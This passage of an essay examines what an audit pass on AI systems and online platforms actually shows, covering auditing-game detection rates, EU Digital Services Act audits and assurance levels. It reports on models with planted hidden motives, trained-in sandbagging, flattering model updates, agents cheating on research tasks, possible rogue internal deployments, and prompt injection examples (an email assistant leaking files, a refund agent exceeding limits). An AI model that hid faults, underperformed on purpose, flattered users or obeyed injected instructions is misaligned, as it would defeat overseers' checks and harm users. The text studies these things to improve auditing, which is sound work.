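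On AuditBench, inside access helped surprisingly little on average. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) reports 44% for the best earlier inside tool and 58% for automated text completion. On document-trained models with the weaker training against admissions, the inside tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent scored three or four points lower with them than with chat alone. But the outside-only tools in this comparison let the agent write the start of the model's reply and remove the chat format. An ordinary chat window allows neither, so an outside auditor would need the developer's help to do either.

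Shenoy and colleagues' own inside tool reached 59%. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that made each model describe its own behaviour. The add-on often produces a correct description when attached to a model it wasn't trained on. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but the current AuditBench paper reports 58% for text completion, which would narrow the gap to one point.

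Inside access helped more in the game from Marks and colleagues. Automated auditors had earlier won it by searching the training data or using tools built from that data. Those wins are a poor guide to audits where the developer keeps the data private or where no particular document caused the fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates activations into readable text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and under 3% of the time with other tools. More data didn't always help. Agents that could search only the early training data did better than agents that could search all of it, because the agents with full access assumed that the cause lay in the later stages and mostly looked there.

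Auditors using only outside methods missed some faults entirely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests of models with a planted loyalty to a particular party. Five outside-only techniques had a detection rate of 0%, even when the auditors knew what activated the behaviour. Reading answers and trying prompts also failed in the sandbagging game, but retraining exposed Cedar. The AI Security Institute, which helped run that game, found inside methods "significantly more promising", although the decoys' odd habits set off its probes.

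How much inside access helps therefore depends on the fault, which an auditor doesn't know in advance. The AuditBench average is a weak reason to refuse an auditor access to a model's weights, because an audit that uses only prompts may have no chance of finding the faults that matter most.

### Detection rates and false alarms

An auditor can catch more faults by accepting more false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents at work, some of which contained falsified claims. The probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsified claims when its threshold was set to flag 2% of innocent conversation turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Yet it scored 0.979 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it ranks records with falsified claims above those without. Someone who saw only that score would expect the probe to catch far more of them.

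Even at a fixed false-alarm rate, a tool's detection rate can vary widely between models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a model's activations. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it flagged 18 of 282 lies (6%) by one model with a planted fault, and between 13% and 99% of lies by seven others.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their add-on has a high false-alarm rate and tends to report behaviours from its own training when a model has none of them. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses when applied to Cedar and Oak, and in 15.8% when applied to AuditBench models, which have other faults but don't sandbag. A single response that mentions sandbagging therefore roughly doubles the odds that the model is a sandbagger, while one that doesn't mention it lowers them by only a fifth, which is very weak evidence for a pass.

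### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Auditors want to find faults that arose by accident in training or that somebody added without telling them. Faults planted for a test are probably easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted faults and reports that training on one narrow subject leaves a mark on a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that faults that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

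Text completion, the best tool on AuditBench, may also owe much of its success to how the researchers planted the faults. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their own behaviour, presumably because a model that continues raw text is likely to reproduce similar text. On models trained with example conversations, its average success rate works out at about 31%. A fault that arose by accident is unlikely to come with documents that describe it.

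Auditors in these games also know, or strongly suspect, that there is something to find, which gives an AuditBench agent good reason to continue even if it has found nothing halfway through. But someone auditing an ordinary commercial model on a deadline has reason to stop if nothing has looked suspicious so far.

In other ways, real faults may be easier to find than planted ones. The red team in the sandbagging game tried to defeat the auditors, whereas nobody designs an accidental fault to be hard to find (though a model may behave better when it recognises a test). Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning.

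Some audits that seem to miss a planted fault may have been tested on a model that barely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To qualify, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven qualified. The paper's own auditing method worked on all seven, but this result applies only to faults that are easy to trigger.

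How the red team builds a model can predict the result of the audit. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors with only outside access did better on models whose output stated the planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Among models with a planted gender bias, one of the inside tools detected less in those that kept more of the original model's quality in conversation. If natural faults also leave the rest of a model intact, they may be harder for auditors to find. But the correlation was modest (−0.40), and it did not appear for every kind of bias.

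Auditors do find faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool helped trace this to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. But such successes can't supply a detection rate, because they don't show how many faults auditors missed.

I expect a rate measured on planted faults to overstate how well audits find diffuse faults, and perhaps to understate how well they find faults that nobody tried to hide.

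 Neither correction comes with a number.

### From a detection rate to the risk after a pass

The risk after a pass depends on the false-alarm rate and the risk before the audit, as well as the detection rate. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the models sent for audit have a material hidden fault, and that the audit catches 60% of those and wrongly fails 10% of sound models. Of 1,000 models, 300 are faulty, and 120 of them pass. 630 of the 700 sound models also pass. The risk that a model that passed is faulty is therefore 120 ÷ 750, or 16%, roughly half the 30% risk before the audit.

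If the audit caught 95% of faults, only 15 faulty models would pass, and the risk would be 15 ÷ 645, or about 2%. The range of results on AuditBench is nearly as wide. If its success rates were detection rates and the other invented numbers stayed the same, the risk after a pass would be 27% at the 22.2% average for the hardest models, and 6% at 86.6%, the rate for text completion on the models it suited best.

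Auditing games can't supply the prior probability of a fault, because the red team decides how many of the models are faulty. If only 5% of models had a fault, a model that passed the weaker audit, which detects 60% of faults, would also have about a 2% risk of being faulty. If 60% of models had one, the risk would be 40%.

### A second audit with the same blind spots

A developer or regulator who finds 16% too high might order a second audit. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first audit's, it passes 48 of the 120 remaining faulty models and 567 of the 630 sound ones. The risk falls to 48 ÷ 615, or about 8%. If the second audit makes the same mistakes on the same models, all 750 pass again and the risk stays at 16%.

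Most pairs of auditors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 60 of the 300 faulty models have faults that no available method can detect, and each audit independently catches three-quarters of the rest. A single audit still catches 60% of the faulty models. A second lowers the risk only to about 12%, and a third to about 11%. Further audits of the same kind don't help, because the 60 models with undetectable faults pass every time, while each audit wrongly fails a few more sound models.

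AuditBench shows that an auditor can find one kind of fault reliably and almost always miss another. With ordinary chat, the agent identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but identified one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, 16 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of including a success. With automated text completion, the agent succeeded on that model in 15 of 16 runs (94%), so a single attempt with this method was more likely to find the fault than 16 attempts with chat.

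A worse tool can also be useful as a second check. Agents with Petri's reports did worse overall than agents with chat alone, and found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs. But in 41 of 64 runs they identified models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone.

Auditors that agree may still share blind spots. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditing agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each checked the same 40 records of AI agents' research work for cheating, and all 120 verdicts were "clean". The auditors also reliably recognised the obvious cheating in five earlier records, so they were not passing everything. But the 120 verdicts would still have been "clean" if all three auditors had missed the same subtle kind of cheating.

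Researchers can measure how much two auditors' misses overlap by giving them the same planted faults. If each auditor misses 40% of the faults and their mistakes are unrelated, about 16% should get past both. If 30% get past both instead, the second audit in the invented example lowers the remaining risk only from 16% to about 14%, and the money might be better spent on an auditor who works differently.

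## Claims that are too narrow or go out of date

An auditor can correctly conclude that a claim is true and still leave readers with the wrong impression. The claim may not cover the harm they care about, or the system may have changed since the audit. Better detection wouldn't help in either case, because the auditor didn't miss any evidence against the claim.

Both problems appear in the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of the largest online platforms and search engines. Companies published 42 of these audit reports in the first two yearly rounds, and more came out in November 2026.

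### How the platform audits work

The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire and pay an independent auditor, who checks at least once a year whether they are meeting their obligations under the Act. Some obligations are narrow, such as sending a receipt to anyone who reports illegal content. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader and require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

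ChatGPT will soon need such an audit. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). A newly listed service has four months before its first audit period begins, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish, so the first report on ChatGPT should be ready by about the end of 2027.

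*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adapts the accountants' audit risk model to this work. For every obligation, the auditor must assess inherent, control and detection risk before carrying out any procedures, and then do enough work to reach reasonable assurance. Like the accounting standards, the regulation sets no numerical target, and it gives no formula for combining the risks.

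The definitions also differ from those in financial auditing. Audit risk here is the risk of any incorrect conclusion, so it includes wrongly failing a platform. Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the law, while control and detection risk concern misstatements. Misstatements are errors or omissions in what the platform tells the auditor or in the test environment it provides. A platform can break the law and still describe its conduct accurately, so multiplying the three risks would not give the probability of wrongly passing a platform, even if an auditor had a figure for each.

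The auditor gives each obligation a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Platforms must give auditors access to data, staff and computer systems. Auditors must test the platform's internal checks and analyse whether the platform complies with each obligation. But they have to test the algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider such tests necessary.

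### The platform's own benchmarks

Under the DSA, platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" way and suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. To turn these words into numbers, the auditor bases the audit criteria on benchmarks that the platform provides and uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the auditor should still pass the platform, with the conclusion "positive with comments".

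Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY audited Facebook against criteria copied from the text of the law, adding Facebook's own definitions where the company had any. Facebook defined "timely" handling of a complaint as 72 hours. It counted a user as frequently posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and then blocked the user for 24 hours. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give legal interpretations, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

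An auditor who accepts such a definition can correctly find that Facebook met it. But a reader who sees only the pass may conclude that Facebook acts against frequent offenders, and may assume a threshold well below seven.

Holznagel argues that a platform's benchmarks can serve as a unit of measurement, but the auditor must still decide what the law requires. Auditors would then sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, and Holznagel thinks their disagreements would help settle what the Act means. A platform could reply that accounting firms have no authority to settle this, and that its legal duties shouldn't depend on which firm it hires. Publishing the benchmarks at least lets outsiders object to them.

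Without an interpretation of the law, an auditor may overlook a problem. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram offered this option, but campaigners complained that the setting didn't stay selected. EY did not raise the issue, presumably because it had no criterion for how easily users should be able to keep their choice.

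### Results of the first three rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the rounds published in late 2024 and late 2025. KPMG audits some of the platforms.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
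| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look far worse than the conclusions on individual obligations because a single failure is enough for a negative opinion. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would fail at least one about 95% of the time. In 2025, only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, and only Snapchat received "positive with comments". Readers therefore learn little from the overall opinion and have to look at the conclusion on each obligation.

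The percentages for single obligations leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and they combine easy and difficult subjects. In 2025, 87% of platforms received a positive conclusion without comments on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, but only 30% received one on reducing the risks. Another 43% received "positive with comments" on risk reduction, 9% failed, and the auditors reached no conclusion on 17%.

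Results for one platform can also change a lot from year to year. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform in 2025, although it kept the same auditor. The size of this change may be exaggerated, because the auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG counted it once for every obligation in that article.

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, reports that first-round auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. These disclosures include figures on how much content a platform removes and why, which an auditor can compare with the company's internal records.

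Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third-round reports in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, but some reports were still missing on 1 December 2026, so there was no complete count of opinions. FTI Consulting failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy, but FTI rejected this argument. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't show whether companies are keeping users safe.

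### What the auditors checked

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 in all 19 first-round reports. Auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether the platform had documented a risk assessment process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. In at least three audits, the auditor recommended clearer internal rules for deciding when this requirement applies, rather than judging whether a particular feature should have had an assessment.

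A pass on that basis is much stronger evidence that the platform has a process for finding risks than that it has found the important ones. X, formerly Twitter, was under investigation over the risk that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of people without their consent. According to Scott and Jahangir, X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as material that people had made elsewhere. An auditor could confirm that X had assessed the risk of AI-generated images without asking about the ones Grok made, which were the regulator's concern.

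The regulation requires auditors to look beyond procedure and analyse whether the countermeasures are effective, including by comparing how the platform dealt with each risk before and after it introduced them. But Holznagel admits that most of the detailed instructions concern how the platform carried out its assessment, which could lead auditors to think they needn't judge the substance.

The technical evidence was thin as well. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", saying that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar disclaimers. Holznagel considers inconsistent behaviour a reason to test an algorithm rather than exclude it from the audit. A reader who missed the disclaimer could easily assume that a pass on systemic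 risk covered the recommendation system, one of the main sources of that risk.

For one obligation, EY described inspecting a notice submitted through Facebook's reporting system and confirming that the sender received an automatic receipt. One test may be enough if the software treats every notice alike, but not for a feed that shows each user something different.

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found inconsistent methods and no advanced techniques for assessing how complex algorithms behave. The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, whose usual methods of gathering evidence suit stable controls, such as a payment approval rule that works the same way each day.

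Audits work less well if the platform's own description of its algorithm is wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok told these accounts that it had chosen 34% of their videos because "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who compared this false explanation with TikTok's documents might find that the two agreed.

### Opinions withheld during investigations

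Auditors left some of the most important obligations unjudged. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both lists included the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The European Commission was already investigating these subjects. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to give no conclusion in many such cases.

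The auditors say they withheld an opinion because the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. This reason has some force. An investigation is a sign that a breach is more likely, so an auditor needs stronger evidence than usual to justify a pass. The obligations were also new and had no settled benchmarks. According to Albert, auditors worry that an opinion could later conflict with the Commission's findings and expose them to legal or professional challenge. Withholding an opinion also at least avoids giving readers false comfort.

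Holznagel replies that nothing in the Act explicitly allows auditors to skip an obligation because a regulator is investigating it. Facebook had not obstructed EY, which reported that the company cooperated fully. The fear of missing evidence is also a better reason to withhold a pass than to withhold a failure, since an auditor who has found a clear breach can report it without the Commission's files. Albert adds that if auditors stayed silent through any appeals as well, the gap could last for years.

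FTI Consulting, by contrast, gave conclusions on obligations under investigation when it audited X in the first round. It was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. X had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while limiting their reach. It treated this only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to consider that the policy might also create risk. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it.

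X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these articles, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating possible breaches. According to KPMG, every conclusion BDO did give was positive, sometimes with comments. But BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although the regulation reserves that result for platforms that have failed at least one obligation. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, also because of the number of investigations.

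Albert sees the switch as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The timing is consistent with that view but doesn't prove X's motive. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, AliExpress also changed auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Still, FTI's negative conclusions on systemic risk were absent from the next report, which did not find that X had fixed the problems.

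A critical auditor can also be too lenient. Zornetta notes that FTI passed X on giving researchers access to public data, while the Commission, in its preliminary findings, accused X of failing to provide that access.

### Advertising outside the legal definition

Article 28(2) of the DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to analyse or predict things such as a person's interests. The Act counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to recommend a lipstick on TikTok, and TikTok receives nothing for promoting the video, the ban doesn't apply.

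In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues tested what this means for teenagers. In December 2025 they ran pairs of automated TikTok accounts, one registered as aged 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming) and connected through Germany. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, which followed politics, because its videos were too hard to classify.

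The accounts spent a day searching for videos on their topic, then watching, liking and saving them. For the next ten days they spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, where they watched and liked matching videos and skipped the rest. The six accounts received 7,095 videos. An AI model examined three frames from each and classified 1,346 as commercial. Two researchers checked a sample of 113 videos and agreed with the model's classification about 90% of the time.

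To measure profiling, the researchers compared the share of an account's commercial videos that matched its interest with the share on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The minors' accounts gave these results:

| Minor's interest | Formal ads that matched | Other commercial videos that matched | Same topic shown to the other minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5 of 89 (6%) |
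| Fitness | none shown | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 192 (5%) |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0 of 193 (0%) |

The last column covers only commercial videos that are not formal ads. Formal ads are the videos that advertisers pay TikTok to show. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with Article 28(2). The clearest sign is that most of the minors received few formal ads. The minor's fitness account saw none, while its adult partner saw 301.

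The evidence that the remaining ads were free of profiling is weak because there were only 28 of them. The gaming result is statistically significant in the researchers' test, but they consider the numbers too small for a reliable inference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives p = 0.08. Across the three accounts, 14% of formal ads matched the minor's interest, compared with 21% for adults, and 28 ads are too few to tell those rates apart.

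The matching was far stronger in commercial videos outside the legal definition. These made up 237 of the 265 commercial videos that the minors saw, so the ban covered only about a tenth of them. Creators had used TikTok's disclosure labels on 14 of the 237.

A feed that shows beauty videos to people who like them will also show them make-up tutorials with discount codes, which are advertisements too, so the high rates don't show that advertisers targeted these accounts. The adults' accounts showed a similar pattern. For a 16-year-old, though, the result is much the same as targeting. The exact percentages may not apply to ordinary users, because the study used only one new account for each combination of age and interest, and all the accounts were in one country.

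These results don't contradict TikTok's auditor, KPMG. KPMG gave a judgment on Article 28(2) in the first round, and no platform failed that provision that year, so KPMG presumably passed TikTok, perhaps with comments. The study reached the same conclusion on formal ads. The study was also done after the second round of reports came out, so neither audit covered the same period.

Broader obligations might cover the influencer videos, especially the duty in Article 28(1) to protect minors' privacy and safety and the duties on systemic risk. But KPMG gave no conclusion on these provisions for TikTok in the first round. A reader could learn that TikTok met the narrow rule on advertising, but not whether it met the wider duty to protect minors.

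The Commission has since issued preliminary findings against TikTok on addictive design in February 2026, on the protection of minors in July and on repeated recommendations of harmful content in November (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) covers the July case. The November findings concern Articles 34 and 35, so they don't show that KPMG's first-round audit was a wrong pass.

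Another gap in the advertising ban is that it applies only when the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. The study's accounts indicated the user's age only through the date of birth entered at registration. A 15-year-old who enters a false date may get an adult's advertising, and the adult accounts for fitness and gaming received a total of 509 formal ads, with statistically significant profiling. TikTok could comply fully with the ban while such a child saw hundreds of profiled ads.

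### When a correct pass expires

A DSA audit covers a period that has ended by the time the report appears. An invented example shows how quickly a correct pass can lose its value. Suppose the risk of a material fault after a pass is 2%. The developer then updates the system every week, and each update has an independent 0.5% chance of introducing a material fault that nobody notices. After a year, the risk is:

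1 − 0.98 × 0.995⁵² ≈ 24%

Even if the audit had been perfect, the risk would still be 23%. When a system changes this often, the age of the audit soon affects the risk more than its quality does.

Auditors must account for changes during the audited period when they choose their samples, and the European Commission specifically mentions algorithms that companies update repeatedly. But KPMG's report on TikTok gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of TikTok's algorithmic systems. Readers therefore could not assume that KPMG had checked every update to TikTok's recommendations during the year, or any later ones.

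A pass can also go out of date because the criteria change, so a platform that passed in 2024 could fail in 2026 without having changed anything. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users to state their age isn't sufficient and high-risk content requires age verification. The guidelines aren't binding, but KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for Article 28.

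A model update can cause problems within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after automated tests gave good results and a small trial suggested that users liked it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, so they weren't an audit. But an outside auditor who had correctly passed the previous version in March would not have protected users in late April. The test results were accurate, but the tests were also too narrow to catch the problem, which was flattery. In its account of the episode that May, OpenAI explained that it had no release test for this, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

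### Faults that appear only in combination

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found that each change had looked beneficial on its own but together they may have made the model flatter people. It believed the new signal had weakened another that had kept flattery in check. Someone who tested each change separately could have passed them all.

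Components that work correctly on their own can still fail when combined, which engineers call an integration fault. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds. Each program could do its own calculations correctly, but the spacecraft still flew too close to the planet.

Similar problems arise when a company connects an AI model to other software. An email assistant might summarise messages accurately, and a separate tool might send messages reliably. Once the company connects the two, a stranger can email the user a hidden instruction to forward private files, and the assistant may follow it, causing a leak that neither component could cause alone.

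After every component passes, an auditor still has many combinations to examine. A system with 20 components has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Most of these probably don't involve any important interaction, but the auditor needs to know how the system works to decide which to ignore.

The TikTok results can be read the same way. The advertising system showed most of the minors few formal ads. TikTok gave creators a tool for labelling commercial videos, as the law requires, and the recommendation system matched videos to users' interests. Together, the three parts showed the minors unlabelled advertising on their favourite subjects.

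Where a platform's internal checks are weak, the Commission's rules suggest analysing how its algorithms interact. The rules also let a platform hire different auditors for different obligations, which can bring in specialist knowledge. But if one auditor examines advertising, another labelling and a third recommendations, all three can reach correct conclusions without anyone testing what a 16-year-old sees.

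## Stating the remaining risk and deciding what to do about it

An auditor can rarely calculate the probability that a pass is wrong, but can still tell readers what the audit covered, which faults it might have missed and when its conclusion stops applying. Readers then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, based on how much harm a fault would do and what else would limit that harm.

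### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI developer. At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and take less on trust.

| Level | Typical access | Length | Estimated cost | Feasible? (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Prompts to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Yes, after early pilots |
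| AAL-2 (moderate) | Part of the inner workings of key systems; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | By about mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps in early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps in late 2027 |

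The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system "can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The system could still have abilities that take skill to draw out. The auditor also takes most of the company's statements at face value, so the audit could miss differences between the company's documents and its practice, or something the company is hiding.

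At AAL-2, the auditor checks more of those statements directly. The auditor would typically conclude that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one system. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the unexamined systems resemble the examined ones, so a secret training run could go unnoticed.

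AAL-3 auditors would watch training runs and releases as they happen. They might conclude from the company's use of computing power that there was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. But they could still miss tampered hardware or a deception that compromised the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

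AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independent teams would check whether a company had kept to agreed restrictions, and they should be able to detect violations even if the company had tried hard to hide them. But a completely new method of evasion, or an unknown weakness in well-studied cryptography, could defeat these teams. Brundage and colleagues write that no verification regime "provides absolute guarantees".

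The levels are more informative than a bare pass because they list the kinds of fault an audit can't find. They don't indicate how likely those faults are, so two AAL-1 audits can leave very different posterior risks. Readers could also mistake a high level for a good result, although an AAL-3 audit might find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

Early in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, piloted a company-wide assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not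 have made them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR also disclosed weaknesses in the arrangement. Companies could withdraw without a public announcement and could redact information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. It wanted to keep good relations with the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader who knows this can at least guess that any errors in the report are more likely to favour the companies.

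More audits may follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, the four in METR's pilot plus Nvidia and SpaceX, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### An upper bound or an abstention

R-BED is a framework for deciding whether to use an AI system. It deals with residual risk in the risk manager's sense. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, requires evaluators to record this risk as an upper bound or to state explicitly that they can't give one. They may never record it as zero. (This is Vishal Kumar Srivastava, not the Srivastava who applied belief functions to auditing.)

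R-BED classifies each claim about the system as supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. If the claim concerns a failure rate, the evaluator must choose the highest tolerable rate before testing. The claim is supported only if the upper confidence limit does not exceed that rate.

Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. Someone hides an instruction in a note that the agent reads, and in 3 of 20 tests the agent tries to pay a refund above its limit. The evaluator then forces 25 such attempts, and none goes through. But a failure rate of up to 13.7% is compatible with that result, and the evaluator had set the maximum at 10%, so the claim that the system blocks these refunds is unresolved. The company adds an independent check on its server, and none of 60 new attempts succeeds. This lowers the limit to 6.0%,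 and the claim is supported. (The rule of three would give 5%, but Srivastava uses a two-sided interval, which is wider.)

Even then, the company may run only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because it has no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never go through.

The evaluator must also consider harm from a system that meets every claim. The refund policy might hurt some customers even if the agent applies it perfectly, and no test for failures would reveal this. Nobody in the example has data on the policy's effects, so the evaluator gives no bound on this harm.

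Upper bounds also guard against overconfidence in layers of safeguards. If two checks fail independently, one 10% of the time and the other 20%, both fail 2% of the time. Without evidence that the failures are independent, Srivastava uses the worst case of 10%, which occurs if the second check fails every time the first does.

Nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions. Srivastava acknowledges that a record can follow all of R-BED's rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Careful evaluators may also have to abstain often. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own audit of safety benchmarks for hidden errors in how they carried it out. None of the results qualified as confirmatory evidence. The audit covered only two models and five benchmarks, so it can't show how common the problem is.

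### What readers take from a pass

Accountants call the difference between what auditors do and what the public expects of them the "expectation gap". *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the professional accountancy body ACCA, draws on a survey of 11,000 members of the public and divides the gap into three parts. People may not know what auditors do (the knowledge gap), and this is the only part that clearer reports can close. Auditors may also not do what the standards require (the performance gap), and the public may want something that audits don't yet provide (the evolution gap).

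The term "reasonable assurance" adds to the confusion. Gray, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptions and misperceptions regarding the unqualified auditor's report*, held focus groups with finance chiefs, bankers, analysts, private investors and auditors. People who used audit reports often misinterpreted the term, as well as "materiality" and "sampling". The private investors said they got financial data from other sources and didn't look for the auditor's report, so a better-worded report might never reach them. Law (2008), in *Auditors' perceptions of reasonable assurance in audit work*, found a difference among auditors too, with partners in audit firms having a higher perception of reasonable assurance than their staff.

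Readers also take a clean report as assurance about matters it doesn't cover. When auditors, bankers and private investors assessed the same hypothetical company, the bankers and investors were less confident than the auditors that an audit would have detected fraud. Yet the clean report gave them more confidence than it gave the auditors in the company's management, its soundness as an investment and its ability to meet its strategic goals.

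The gap between readers' and auditors' confidence seems to be widest for the weakest audits. In an experiment in *Managing Expectations* (2025), experienced auditors and MBA students standing in for private investors judged a company's sustainability information. The students recognised that limited assurance is weaker than reasonable assurance, but they did not lower their confidence enough to match the auditors. An earlier version of the paper reports no significant gap when the company had obtained reasonable assurance. If readers of AI audits react the same way, they will overrate AAL-1 audits the most, and those are the easiest for companies to commission.

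A more finely graded report may not help. In experimental markets, investors made worse decisions when auditors could give a graded assessment than when they could only pass or fail a company. The AALs grade the auditor's confidence rather than the company, so this result may not apply to them. But it is a good reason to test whether readers understand the levels before anyone relies on them.

### False comfort and partial assurance

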